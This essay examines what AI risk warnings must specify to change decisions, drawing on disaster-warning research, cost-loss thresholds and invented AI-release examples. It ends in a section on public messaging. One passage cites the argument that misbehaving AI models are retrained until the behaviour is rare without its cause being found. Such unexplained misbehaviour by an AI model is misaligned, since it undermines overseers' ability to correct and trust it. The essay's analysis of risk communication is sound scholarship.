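# What an AI risk warning must specify to change decisions

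## What a warning is and how its effects are studied

A warning is a message that tells someone about a possible harm in time for them to reduce it. Public agencies warn residents about floods and chemical leaks, manufacturers print warnings on their products, and researchers, companies and governments now issue many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). Social scientists began studying how people respond to disaster warnings in the 1950s, and their work provides much of the evidence on why some warnings lead people to act while others only raise concern.

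Take two invented messages about the same danger. A newspaper prints this:

> AI models are learning to break into hospital computer systems. The danger is serious, and society must face it now.

The head of IT at a hospital receives this:

> From the national cybersecurity agency to every hospital that runs the Tallow records system: attackers are using AI models to get past its login page and lock staff out of patient files. Install update 4.2 by 6 p.m. on Friday. If you cannot, take the login page off the internet until you have installed it.

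In everyday speech, both of these messages are warnings. Strictly, the newspaper's message is a statement of concern, a claim that a danger exists or matters which gives no recipient anything to do. It may be true and well worth printing, but a head of IT who believes it has no reason to act differently. The agency's message has an addressee, the person or body named as having to act, and a protective action, the step the addressee should take to reduce the harm.

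Actionability is the degree to which a recipient can tell from a warning what to do and is able to do it. The fallback in the agency's last sentence matters because a hospital whose supplier has not yet delivered update 4.2 can understand the instruction but cannot follow it.

### From receiving a message to acting on it

The standard account of how people respond to a warning comes from *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). People first have to notice the message, and they may miss it if they are out of range of a siren or only half-listening to the television. They then have to understand it, which here means attaching their own meaning to the words. One reader of a flood warning may picture a wall of water and another ankle-deep water, and a 50% chance sounds close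 to certain to some people and unlikely to others. People then judge whether to believe the message, whether the danger applies to them, and what to do about it. Even then, they may not act on their decision. For example, a family that has decided to leave may stay behind to look for a missing pet.

People do not always take these steps in the same order, and they can skip some. They also go through the sequence again each time they get new information. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) still uses the 1990 sequence but adds further outcomes. Two of these recur throughout the research: self-efficacy, the recipient's belief that they can carry out the proposed action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action would reduce the harm.

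Most people do not act on the first warning they hear. They turn on the radio, ring a relative, or ask what the neighbours mean to do. Researchers call this milling, and according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) it occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source. People first assume they are safe, and they revise that assumption by checking with others. Families also tend to wait until everyone is together, and then need time to pack or fill the car with petrol.

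The wording of a message can lengthen or shorten this pause. Mileti and Sorensen argue against very short warnings, which they say send people on an "information scavenger hunt" in which they rely on friends and superstition to fill the gaps. They also found that most people will not follow an instruction unless the message gives a reason that makes sense to them.

### What disaster research says a warning should contain

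Mileti and Sorensen listed five elements of a public warning: the hazard, guidance, location, time and source. Researchers have since expanded the hazard element to include the hazard's impact on people. The table below compares the five elements with the four parts that label designers usually count in a product warning: a signal word, the hazard, the consequence and the instruction.

| Content | What the recipient learns | Example from Mileti and Sorensen | Counterpart on a product label |
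|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who is sending the message | The mayor, civil defence, local scientists and the Red Cross together | No separate part |
| Hazard and impact | What may happen and how it would hurt people | A wall of water 20 feet high, moving at 40 miles an hour | Hazard and consequence |
| Location | Who is in danger and who is not | The area between Second and Fifth Streets | No separate part |
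| Guidance | What to do | Go to ground higher than the top of City Hall | Instruction |
| Time | By when to do it | Be north of Highway 72 by 9:45 p.m. | No separate part |

A product label can leave out the location and deadline that a warning delivered far from the danger must state. On a bottle of bleach, for example, the signal word "Warning" indicates how severe the danger is. The rest of the label might explain that bleach mixed with acid gives off chlorine gas (the hazard), that the gas damages the lungs (the consequence), and that the user should never mix bleach with other cleaners (the instruction). The label needs no location because it is attached to the dangerous product, and no deadline because it applies at every use.

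The examples in the table are concrete because vague warnings fail in predictable ways. Households differ in what they consider high ground, and Mileti and Peek (2000) point out in *The social psychology of public response to warnings* that some people might take "evacuate" to mean going as far as the front yard. They also advise telling people outside the danger zone that they are safe, and why, because some of them will otherwise leave and block the roads. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to go, and 83% of those who left cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. A good description of the hazard also helps people understand the guidance. For example, people told that the risk is in the air can see why they should close the car windows.

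Thirty years later, the list had changed little. In *The Warning Lexicon*, Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) turned it into ready-made phrases for Wireless Emergency Alerts, the text-like messages that US authorities can send to every capable phone in a chosen area. They broke 470 message templates from eight metropolitan areas into individual statements, had specialists check them, and ended with 112 protective actions across 48 hazards. Each message gives the source, hazard, location, guidance and time, in that order.

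Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, coded 6,080 alerts sent between 2012 and 2022 and found all five contents in only 8.5% of them. Source and time were the contents most often missing. Sutton (2025), in *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, attributed much of this to weak requirements. Only one person in a jurisdiction has to take FEMA's two-hour online course, and the monthly proficiency check tests only whether staff can operate the software, so a message reading "Test, Test, Test" is enough to pass. Since even professionals whose whole job is to get people out of danger often omit these contents, it would be unsurprising if messages about AI omitted them too.

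### What happens when one content is missing

*Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) tested which of the five recommended contents a warning most needs. The experiment covered two hazards, a wildfire and a chemical release, with seven versions of the message for each. One version was complete, and others lacked the source, the hazard with its impact, the location, the time or the guidance. The team measured understanding, belief, whether people felt the message applied to them, their ability to decide, self-efficacy, response efficacy, information seeking and trust in the organisation. Different omissions affected different outcomes, and the pattern differed between the two hazards. This is evidence against any single ranking of the five contents, and a reason for caution about applying a ranking to a third kind of danger.

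In an older experiment, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) also removed one type of content at a time. *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* reports the share of participants who scored above the median on each outcome, which gives a rough idea of the effect sizes.

| Version of the message | Understood what action to take | Understood the risk | Felt it applied to them | Inclined to mill before acting |
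|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52% | 55% | 50% | 46% |
| No guidance | 17% | 60% | 54% | 66% |
| No hazard | 47% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| No location | 59% | 53% | 44% | 50% |
| No time | 58% | 68% | 54% | 40% |
| No source | 64% | 70% | 62% | 40% |

Participants whose warning lacked guidance understood the risk about as well as anyone else, but few knew what to do about it, and more of them wanted to look for further information first. Those whose warning lacked the hazard had a fair idea of what to do but much less sense that the danger concerned them. Both effects held in regressions that controlled for participants' backgrounds. Removing guidance had a standardised coefficient of −0.46 on understanding the action (zero would mean no relationship), and removing the hazard had one of −0.27 on understanding the risk. Dropping the source appeared to help, which is odd and may be chance,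 since only guidance and hazard stood out as key in the regressions.

A statement of concern closely resembles the version without guidance. If the result also applies to statements of concern, such a statement can fully convince people that a risk exists and still leave them not knowing what to do.

Bean's team also surveyed 496 residents of Boulder, Colorado, who had received a wireless alert during the flood of September 2013. Those who reported getting more information about what to do, which places would flood and by when to act also reported understanding the message better. Information about what to do and by when was also associated with a stronger sense that the danger applied to them. Time thus mattered in Boulder, though participants in the experiment hardly seemed to miss it. The difference may be that a deadline means more when the water is actually rising. However, the interviews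 took place at least nine months after the flood, and people who took it seriously may remember being told more.

A warning's effect also depends on more than whether it has all five contents. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared messages built from the Lexicon with ordinary ones across five hazards, including blackouts and infectious disease. The Lexicon messages produced more understanding, belief and self-efficacy than incomplete ordinary messages, and they also did better than complete ordinary messages, so wording and arrangement must account for some of the effect. The evidence for any particular order is weaker. Bean and colleagues found only a weak statistical advantage for the best order they tried, and in interviews and focus groups a different order suited longer messages.

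### What the studies measure

Results like these are easy to overinterpret, because "the warning worked" can refer to at least four outcomes. These include attention (whether people noticed and read the message), understanding (whether they took from it roughly what the sender intended), intention (what they say they would do) and behaviour (what they do). A message can succeed on any of these and fail on the next.

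Most experiments on warning messages measure perceptions, such as understanding and belief, rather than behaviour. *The Warning Lexicon* gives three reasons not to treat stated intention as a substitute for behaviour. A hypothetical scenario lacks the smoke, sirens and departing neighbours that people use when making real decisions. When nothing is at stake, people overestimate how readily they would protect themselves. And a questionnaire cannot reproduce the obstacles of the day, such as the car being elsewhere. The Boulder survey came closer to measuring behaviour by asking when people had begun to avoid flooded areas. The message contents that mattered for those delays differed somewhat from those that mattered for understanding.

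There is good evidence that complete warnings help people understand a danger and know what to do about it, but weaker evidence that they change what people do. For warnings about AI, signatures and news coverage are evidence of attention, and a company's promise is evidence of intention. A postponed release or a patched server would be evidence of changed behaviour.

### Where the comparison with disasters strains

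Warnings about AI include open letters, public statements and system cards. An open letter is a published message, usually with many signatories, that calls on governments, companies or the public to act. A public statement is a shorter declaration of a position, which an organisation issues or individuals sign. A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. All three can include the five contents, but they differ from the warnings tested in the experiments above, which alerted private individuals to imminent danger.

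AI warnings usually go to organisations. A resident who reads a flood alert understands it, believes it and decides what to do alone or with family. In a company or a ministry, different people take those steps, so a warning can convince the engineer who reads it without reaching anyone who has the authority to act. Mileti and Sorensen devote a chapter to such failures among the bodies that handle disaster warnings. Officials stall because nobody has settled whose decision it is, because they fear liability, or because acting costs money. Before Mount St. Helens erupted in 1980, the US Forest Service wanted to evacuate land that a lumber company was harvesting. The warning policy was revised repeatedly because of the dispute, and both sides compromised. The volcano happened to erupt on a Sunday, when nobody was logging. This research on organisations is probably a better guide for AI warnings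 than the phone-alert experiments, though it consists mostly of case histories and can't be used to estimate percentages.

Many of the dangers in AI warnings also have no precedent. FEMA's original guidelines for wireless alerts, which *The Warning Lexicon* largely follows, reserved alerts for severe events that required action immediately or within the hour and had at least an even chance of happening. Few AI warnings would meet these criteria. People who doubt a flood alert can check the river, but those who doubt that a future model will be dangerous can consult mainly other people's opinions, so milling may go on for months. This makes a clear description of the hazard more useful but also harder to write, because the sender cannot point to a previous case.

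The most fundamental difference is that the recipient of an AI risk warning may be causing the danger. Mileti and Sorensen list three kinds of protective action: taking shelter, moving away, and blocking or diverting the impact. They do not include stopping the hazard at its source, because nobody can stop a hurricane. People who warn an AI developer often want it to do just that, but the developer would bear the losses from stopping while much of the benefit would go to others. By contrast, a resident who ignores an evacuation order risks their own safety.

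Dam failures are closer to the case of AI. In 1972 a dam made of mining waste failed on Buffalo Creek in West Virginia. The mining company responsible for it did not think raising the alarm was its job, and the public officials who could have warned the valley were not alerted in time. An AI developer is often in that company's position, since it helped create the danger and has the closest view of it. The developer may also be the one the warning is meant for.

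## When a warning can change a decision

A recipient can believe a warning, raise their estimate of the danger, and still be right to carry on as before. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to work out when this happens. It compares the cost of protecting yourself with the expected loss from going unprotected. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) applies it to six-hour forecasts of extreme rain.

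### The cost-loss model

Suppose a council must decide each winter evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs an amount C whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on untreated roads, the accidents cost a larger amount, L. Gritting prevents only a share of that loss, e, because some drivers will skid anyway. The probability of ice is p. The council's expected costs are:

- if it grits: C + p(1 − e)L
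- if it does not: pL

Gritting is the cheaper choice when C + p(1 − e)L is less than pL. Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

**p > C/(eL)**

The right-hand side is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. This ratio is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting costs the decision-maker less than not acting.

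Action thresholds are often low. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for raisin drying and 0.125 for winter gritting, and *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather forecaster, treats 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. A raisin grower who protects the crop at a 3% chance of rain will usually do so unnecessarily but still save money over the years.

*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) uses ten million simulated earthquakes to estimate how much alerts reduce losses. For a user whose damage costs 100 times as much as taking precautions, alerts cut losses by 28% if the user acted only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely. Acting at 5% cut losses by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts were false. The calculation leaves out any loss of trust, which ruins the villagers in the fable that Roulston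 and Smith recast as a cost-loss problem in *The boy who cried wolf*.

### An invented example: delaying a release

In an example with invented figures, a company is about to release an AI model that might help criminals shut down hospital computer systems. Delaying the release to add safeguards would cost $20 million. The harm, if it happened, would cost $2 billion, and the delay would halve it. The action threshold, the probability of harm above which the delay is worth its cost, is therefore 20/(0.5 × 2,000), or 2%.

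| Probability of harm | Expected cost of delaying | Expected cost of releasing now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 million | $10 million | Release |
| 1% | $30 million | $20 million | Release |
| 2% | $40 million | $40 million | Either |
| 3% | $50 million | $60 million | Delay |

If the company initially puts the probability at 0.5%, a warning that raises its estimate to 1% doubles the estimate but doesn't change the decision. A warning that raises the estimate to 3% makes delay worth $10 million in expectation.

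In the table, the company pays for all of the harm. Suppose instead that it pays for only a tenth, and hospitals and patients bear the rest. Its potential loss falls to $200 million, and its threshold rises to 20%. At a probability of 3%, it would be spending $20 million to save itself an expected $3 million. A regulator that counts the whole loss still has a threshold of 2%. If the probability is between 2% and 20%, the regulator would want the company to spend the money and the company would not, even if they agree on every number.

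### What the sender has to supply

A statement of concern can raise a recipient's estimate of p, and perhaps of L. But C and e depend on the particular action, so a recipient with no action to consider cannot calculate a threshold or tell whether 3% is a high or low probability.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give a value for every term in the decision to evacuate the area around Mount Vesuvius. They put the cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 a person. They valued a life at €800,000, which they inferred from an official offer of €30,000 to families willing to move away permanently. They estimated that an evacuation would save the lives of about 10% of residents if the volcano erupted. On these figures, evacuation is justified when the probability of an eruption exceeds 8,000/(0.1 × 800,000), or 10%. Anyone who thinks €800,000 is too low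 can change it and recalculate the threshold.

At the nearby Campi Flegrei, where an eruption could start in many different places, the calculated threshold for evacuation was only 1%. The calculation used the same evacuation cost and value of a life as the one for Vesuvius, but it used the probability that a flow of hot gas and ash would reach a particular square kilometre, where it would kill nearly everyone. A 5% chance of a flow reaching one neighbourhood is therefore more than enough to justify evacuation, although a 5% chance of an eruption at Vesuvius is too low. A probability is of little use to a decision-maker unless the warning also states which event it refers to.

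The model also helps identify who should receive a warning. In the release example, a warning of a 5% probability gives the company no financial reason to delay, but it does give a regulator a reason to order a delay, if the regulator has that power. Alternatively, the sender could ask lawmakers to make the company liable for more of the harm. If the company had to bear half of it, its threshold would fall from 20% to 4%. Lowering the cost of acting also reduces the threshold, as Marzocchi and Woo note of food rations or a living allowance for evacuees.

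### Lead time

Lead time, the time between receiving a warning and the harm, affects the threshold through e. An action that takes longer than the time left prevents almost none of the harm. In the release example, once anyone can download the model, the company can no longer delay the release, and withdrawing the model might prevent only a small part of the harm. If withdrawal also cost $20 million and prevented 1% of the harm, the threshold would be 100%, so the company would break even only if the harm was certain.

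Marzocchi and Woo treat e as growing with the number of days since the evacuation call. Some people leave late because they are frail, fear looters or distrust scientists. The probability of an eruption can climb gradually, rise in steps, or shoot up in the last few days. In that last case, a 10% threshold leaves much less time to get people out. Waiting until the danger is obvious can therefore leave too little time for the action to work.

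Cheap preparations partly solve this problem because they have lower thresholds. Near a volcano, officials can put emergency services on alert or commandeer buses long before they would order an evacuation. In the release example, suppose a plan for withdrawing the model quickly would cost $200,000 and prevent 1% of the harm. Its threshold is 1%, so at a probability of 1.5% the plan is justified even though the delay is not. Minson and colleagues draw the same contrast for earthquakes. Getting under a desk takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even on a weak alert, whereas an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million.

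### When it pays to find out more

Some warnings are requests to investigate before doing anything drastic. Doctors face this choice whenever they consider ordering a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test first between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

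Information has value for a decision only if it could change that decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* gives the example of a patient with typical angina, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98% and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at 76% anyway, so the test is not worth doing for diagnosis.

The same calculation works for the AI release. Suppose the probability of harm is 1%, and a safety test would flag 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of harmless ones. A flag would raise the probability to about 8.3%, above the 2% threshold, and a clean result would lower it to about 0.1%. The test would flag the model about 11% of the time, and delaying the release would then be worth about $63 million. Averaged over both results, the test is worth up to $6.8 million. A weaker test whose flag only doubled the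 odds of harm would be worth nothing, because the probability would stay just below 2%.

Even the good test is worth nothing to the company that bears a tenth of the loss, because 8.3% is far below the company's threshold of 20%. On these numbers, a regulator should pay for a test that the company has no financial reason to run. A warning that calls for "more research" may have the same problem if no research result would change what its recipient does.

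Investigating also takes time. Marzocchi and Woo ask whether officials who have already passed the evacuation threshold should wait for the next scientific bulletin, in case the threat subsides. They find that, if the threat is as likely to rise as to fall, officials should evacuate at once when waiting would leave more than another 10% of people behind. A delay of a day or two might do that around Naples, where roads could jam.

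*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI lab that can pause development to do safety research. Pausing for another month is worthwhile if what the lab learns reduces risk by more than waiting adds. In one illustration, a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show that a pause can reduce overall risk even when waiting is dangerous.

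### Whether people decide this way

The cost-loss model describes what a decision-maker should do to keep expected costs down. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether it also describes what people do. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of a patient with a 50% chance of a blood clot in the lung, and varied the benefits and harms of treatment. Everyone chose to treat when the benefits far outweighed the harms, 98% did in the intermediate case, and only 39% did when the harms were greater. The probability was the same in every case, so something other than p changed the decisions.

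However, the participants did not follow the formula exactly. In the least favourable case, 61% withheld treatment even though the expected-value rule still recommended it. The team had told them the rule beforehand, and most said they knew the principles of decision analysis. A model that combined calculation with anticipated regret fitted their choices better. The sample was small and the patients were hypothetical, but the study suggests that recipients weigh costs and benefits and decide for themselves how much each one matters. Someone who would feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it will want a higher probability before acting.

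### When nobody knows the probability

Experts may disagree enormously about the value of p in the formula. On 6 April 2009, after three months of smaller tremors, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila in Italy. In *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016) worked out what forecasters could have calculated at the time. Counting the increased number of tremors raised the daily probability of a major earthquake from 0.002% to 0.01%, too low to justify evacuation. Including the growing proportion of larger tremors as well raised it to 0.45%, enough to justify moving people out of the most vulnerable buildings.

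Both estimates came from the same earthquake catalogue, so the difference between them came from the choice of method. The higher estimate isn't necessarily the better one, because the team was working with hindsight and had not yet tested the method on swarms of tremors that weren't followed by a major earthquake. Even at 0.45%, the chance of no major earthquake that day was more than 99%.

Estimates for advanced AI are even harder to check, because there is no record of past catastrophes to compare them with. The effect of an action is also uncertain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 24-month pause that all competing AI developers observe. If AI would take off over 18 months at full speed, the pause cuts the probability of global catastrophe from 80% to 6.7%. If it would take 36 months, the pause cuts the probability from 87% to 26.1%. The pause therefore removes about 92% of the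 risk in the first case and 70% in the second. These percentages are the values of e, and using the lower one would raise the action threshold by roughly a third. The uncertainty about e matters much less here than a 45-fold disagreement about p would.

Deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on a probability or on how to calculate one, does not always prevent a decision. Suppose credible estimates of the probability of harm from the invented AI release run from 3% to 30%. The regulator, whose threshold is 2%, should order a delay whichever estimate is right. The company, whose threshold is 20%, must narrow the range before it can decide. It therefore helps to work out the threshold before arguing about the probability, because the argument may not affect the decision. Another approach is to tie action to something testers can observe. AI developers do this with capability thresholds,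 which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply specified safeguards.

### Losses that are irreversible or have no limit

A council grits its roads on many nights, so it can reasonably judge its policy by the average cost. Average cost is a less suitable guide when a single loss could end everything. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* course notes warn that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below a client's cost-loss ratio, yet the catastrophe could still ruin the client if it happened. Richardson replaces money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding. Someone who dreads a huge loss will then pay for protection at a lower probability than C/(eL).

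Irreversibility is a further reason to act early. A company can release a delayed model next month, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have already copied. Delay has value because it keeps both options open. If that value is $5 million in the release example, the net cost of delaying falls to $15 million and the threshold falls to 1.5%.

As L grows without limit, though, the threshold falls to zero, so treating the loss as infinite justifies any action with the slightest chance of helping, whatever its downsides. The same reasoning can justify opposite actions. One person could demand a halt to AI development because AI might cause human extinction, and another could demand that it speed up because AI might prevent extinction by a pandemic. To choose between them, a decision-maker still has to estimate how much each action would change the probability of extinction.

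### Committees and blame

The model has one decision-maker with one threshold, but a board or ministry has several decision-makers, whose thresholds may differ. Suppose five directors have thresholds of 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 30%, and all accept a warning that puts the probability at 10%. Three of them will want to act, so the proposal passes on a majority vote but fails if the board requires unanimity. Whether a warning leads to action can depend on a voting rule that its sender may not know.

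Individual decision-makers may also be weighing the consequences for themselves instead of for the public. Marzocchi and Woo observe that scientists who fear being accused of a false alarm tend to hold back until they are fairly sure, although a resident might find even a 5% chance of a flow of hot gas and ash intolerable. Fear of blame can also make people quicker to warn. In 2012 an Italian court convicted seven members of the country's High Risk Commission, six of them scientists, of manslaughter for failing to communicate the danger before the L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeal court later acquitted the six scientists. A few months after the convictions, as the BBC reported in *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?*, officials in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany responded to a series of tremors by advising thousands of people to sleep in cars or shelters, but no major earthquake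 came. A spokesperson for Italy's civil protection department said that scientists who thought a risk lay somewhere between zero and 40% would now report 40% to protect themselves.

In a version of the formula for such cases, an official who cares only about blame should act when p exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the blame for acting needlessly and M is the blame for failing to act before a disaster. If M is nine times F, the official will act when p exceeds 10%, regardless of how the action affects everyone else. A written warning to a named official probably increases M, since the official can no longer claim not to have known. A higher M makes the official more likely to act, but it doesn't make the action more likely to be worthwhile.

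### The precautionary reply

Some people argue that when the possible harm is grave and nobody knows its probability, decision-makers should take precautions instead of trying to calculate the risk. The best-known statement of this precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

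In that form, the principle is compatible with the cost-loss model. Marzocchi and Woo describe their own approach as precautionary, and a 10% threshold means accepting that as many as nine evacuations in ten may prove unnecessary. Stronger versions of the principle would forbid an activity until its developers have shown that it is safe, or would have decision-makers choose the option with the least bad worst case.

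The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions also carry risks. Delaying an AI model might delay a medical discovery or a defence against hackers, so the principle would forbid both releasing the model and delaying it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version, in which planning for the worst case is reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and could not accept the worst outcome. People dispute whether AI meets the second condition, since the expected gains are the main reason for building it.

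Even the narrower version removes only the probability, p, from the calculation. A sender who appeals to precaution still has to propose an action, and the decision-maker still needs to know how much less bad it would make the worst case and what it would cost.

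## How precisely the danger must be described

A long description of a danger can still omit the detail the recipient needs. The sender can be precise about the mechanism (how the harm would happen), the consequence, the people it would hurt, the likelihood and the timing. Each detail helps with a different part of the decision, as in the hypothetical attack on hospitals that use the Tallow records system.

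| Detail | What it helps the recipient decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which action would interrupt the harm | Attackers get in through the login page |
| Consequence | How much protection is worth paying for | Staff cannot open patient files |
| Who would suffer | Whether the danger is theirs to deal with | Hospitals that run Tallow, and their patients |
| Likelihood | Whether the risk exceeds their action threshold | One such hospital in ten this month |
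| Timing | Which actions they can finish first | Attacks will probably begin this weekend |

A warning that AI could cause human extinction specifies the consequence and who would suffer it. People who call such warnings vague usually mean that the warnings leave out the mechanism, likelihood or timing.

The mechanism matters because the same harm can call for different actions. Suppose a developer hears that criminals may use its model to attack hospitals. If they would use it through the developer's website, the developer can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Closing accounts would not stop criminals who steal a copy and run it on their own computers, so the developer would need better security to prevent the theft.

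Sometimes nobody knows the mechanism behind a danger. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts AI failures with the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse, so they knew what to change. The supplement argues that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

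### Describing the impact of a storm

Weather services used to warn mainly about the weather itself, such as the expected wind speed. Many now issue impact-based warnings, which add what the weather is likely to do, such as bring down branches or close roads. These are meant to help people who cannot picture the effects of a given wind speed.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether the extra detail changes what people do. *Effects of impact-based warnings and behavioural recommendations for extreme weather events* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2018) compared four earlier studies, of which two found an effect on people's response and two did not. One of the null results came from Potter and colleagues, who showed 1,364 New Zealanders a warning about an invented storm in 2015. The half whose warning described the impacts felt more threatened and understood the possible effects better,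 but were no more inclined to act overall.

The Swiss team then ran its own experiment, which *To act or not to act* (Weyrich, 2020) describes in full. The 1,121 participants imagined that they were hiking in the foothills of the Jura when a thunderstorm warning reached their phones. Everyone saw the standard text, which gave the time, area, wind speed and rainfall. Some also saw a list of impacts, such as flash floods and falling trees, others also saw safety advice, and a third group saw both. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

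| Warning | Concerned for my safety | Understand the threat | Know how to respond | Would stop the hike at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.34 | 3.92 | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| With impacts | 3.50 | 4.05 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| With advice | 3.54 | 4.21 | 4.17 | 3.95 |
| With both | 3.74 | 4.29 | 4.26 | 4.22 |

Adding both impacts and advice raised the intention to stop by a modest 0.36 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Impacts alone raised it by about 0.15 standard deviations. Surprisingly, advice helped people understand the threat more than a list of impacts did, possibly because the advice also described the danger. Someone who reads "avoid stream beds" can work out that streams may flood.

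*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports the same team's test of real warnings, rather than imaginary hikers, through a Swiss weather app in the winter of 2018–19. Users received wind warnings with general safety advice, and a random half also received descriptions of impacts such as falling branches and damaged roofs. Among the 1,426 respondents who said the warning affected them, adding the impacts made no detectable difference to what they reported doing or planning (p = 0.963). People responded slightly more strongly to more severe warnings and to warnings they read closer to the event.

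The team's explanation is that people in a real storm act on fear, and the standard warning already creates enough of it. This may be right, but the effect of timing is weak evidence for it, because people who had already acted scored higher than people who only planned to, and those who answered many hours before the wind had had less time to act. The respondents had also chosen to install the app and answer a survey, and there was no extreme storm that winter.

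The null result may also depend on how familiar the danger is. Most adults know that strong wind brings down branches, so telling them again adds little. But few hospital managers could say what an AI-assisted attack on their records system would do to the operating theatres. Describing the consequences might therefore help more with AI than with wind, though these experiments cannot establish that.

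### Explicit consequences on product labels

Researchers have studied a similar choice of wording in product warnings, such as whether a label says that a cleaner is harmful or that it will burn your eyes. In *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings*, Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues (1991) varied how specifically labels on four common products described the injury. People who saw explicit labels rated the possible injuries as more severe and intended to be more careful. The researchers concluded that labels without explicit consequences may not change people's intentions at all. In *Costs and benefits*, an experiment with 174 people, diet-pill labels that spelled out the consequences of each hazard also increased expected compliance, compared with labels that left readers to infer them.

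Manufacturers may worry that explicit warnings will reduce sales. Vaubel (1990) found some support for this in *Effects of Warning Explicitness on Consumer Product Purchase Intentions*. In the first experiment, 66 people were more likely to choose products with less explicit warnings. In the second, people compared both kinds of label on nine products. They preferred the less explicit label on two products and the explicit one on one, and showed no significant preference on the other six. AI developers may have the same worry about describing their models' dangers frankly, though on this evidence the effect on sales is inconsistent.

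All of these studies measured what people said they would do. They suggest that naming a specific consequence helps people take a danger seriously, which matters most when they would otherwise underestimate it.

### Saying that a severe harm is unlikely

A vivid description of a consequence may lose much of its effect if the sender then admits that the consequence is improbable. The UK's Met Office issues amber warnings both for moderate impacts that are likely and for severe impacts that are unlikely. In *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023) asked 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber how they would respond to each.

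When a written description accompanied the colour, participants rated their concern at 51 out of 100 for the likely, moderate event and 46 for the unlikely, severe one. They also trusted the warning of the severe event slightly less and were slightly less inclined to act on it. They rated its potential impact as less severe, at 52 against 56, although the text described a more damaging storm. People who saw only the word "amber" reported a concern of 54, so explaining that the severe event was unlikely made people less worried than giving no explanation. A diagram that plotted likelihood against impact brought concern back up to 54.

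This is a problem for anyone warning about rare catastrophes. Even a small probability of catastrophe can justify action, but many readers seem to treat "unlikely" as a reason to relax. One possible remedy, which Taylor's team did not test, is to give the action threshold next to the probability. A 3% chance of harm sounds low until the reader learns that the precaution is justified at any probability above 2%.

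Without a probability, the recipient of a warning has nothing to compare with the threshold. Research on AI often omits it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed studies of bias in hiring software and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express a probability. Three-quarters of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary. That variation can change the conclusion. Suppose two tools both select women at 85% of the rate for men on average, and anything below 80% counts as unfair. The tool with more variable results is more likely to fall below 80%.

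When the evidence is thin, Wilson's team suggests giving a range, such as 25% to 50%, and saying how strong the knowledge behind it is. As in the release example, a range is enough for a decision if all of it lies on one side of the recipient's threshold.

### Which AI dangers move the public

Campaigners have begun to test which descriptions of AI risk work best. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 people in the United States 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each of 15 questions presented four messages, and participants picked the most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, with extinction last.

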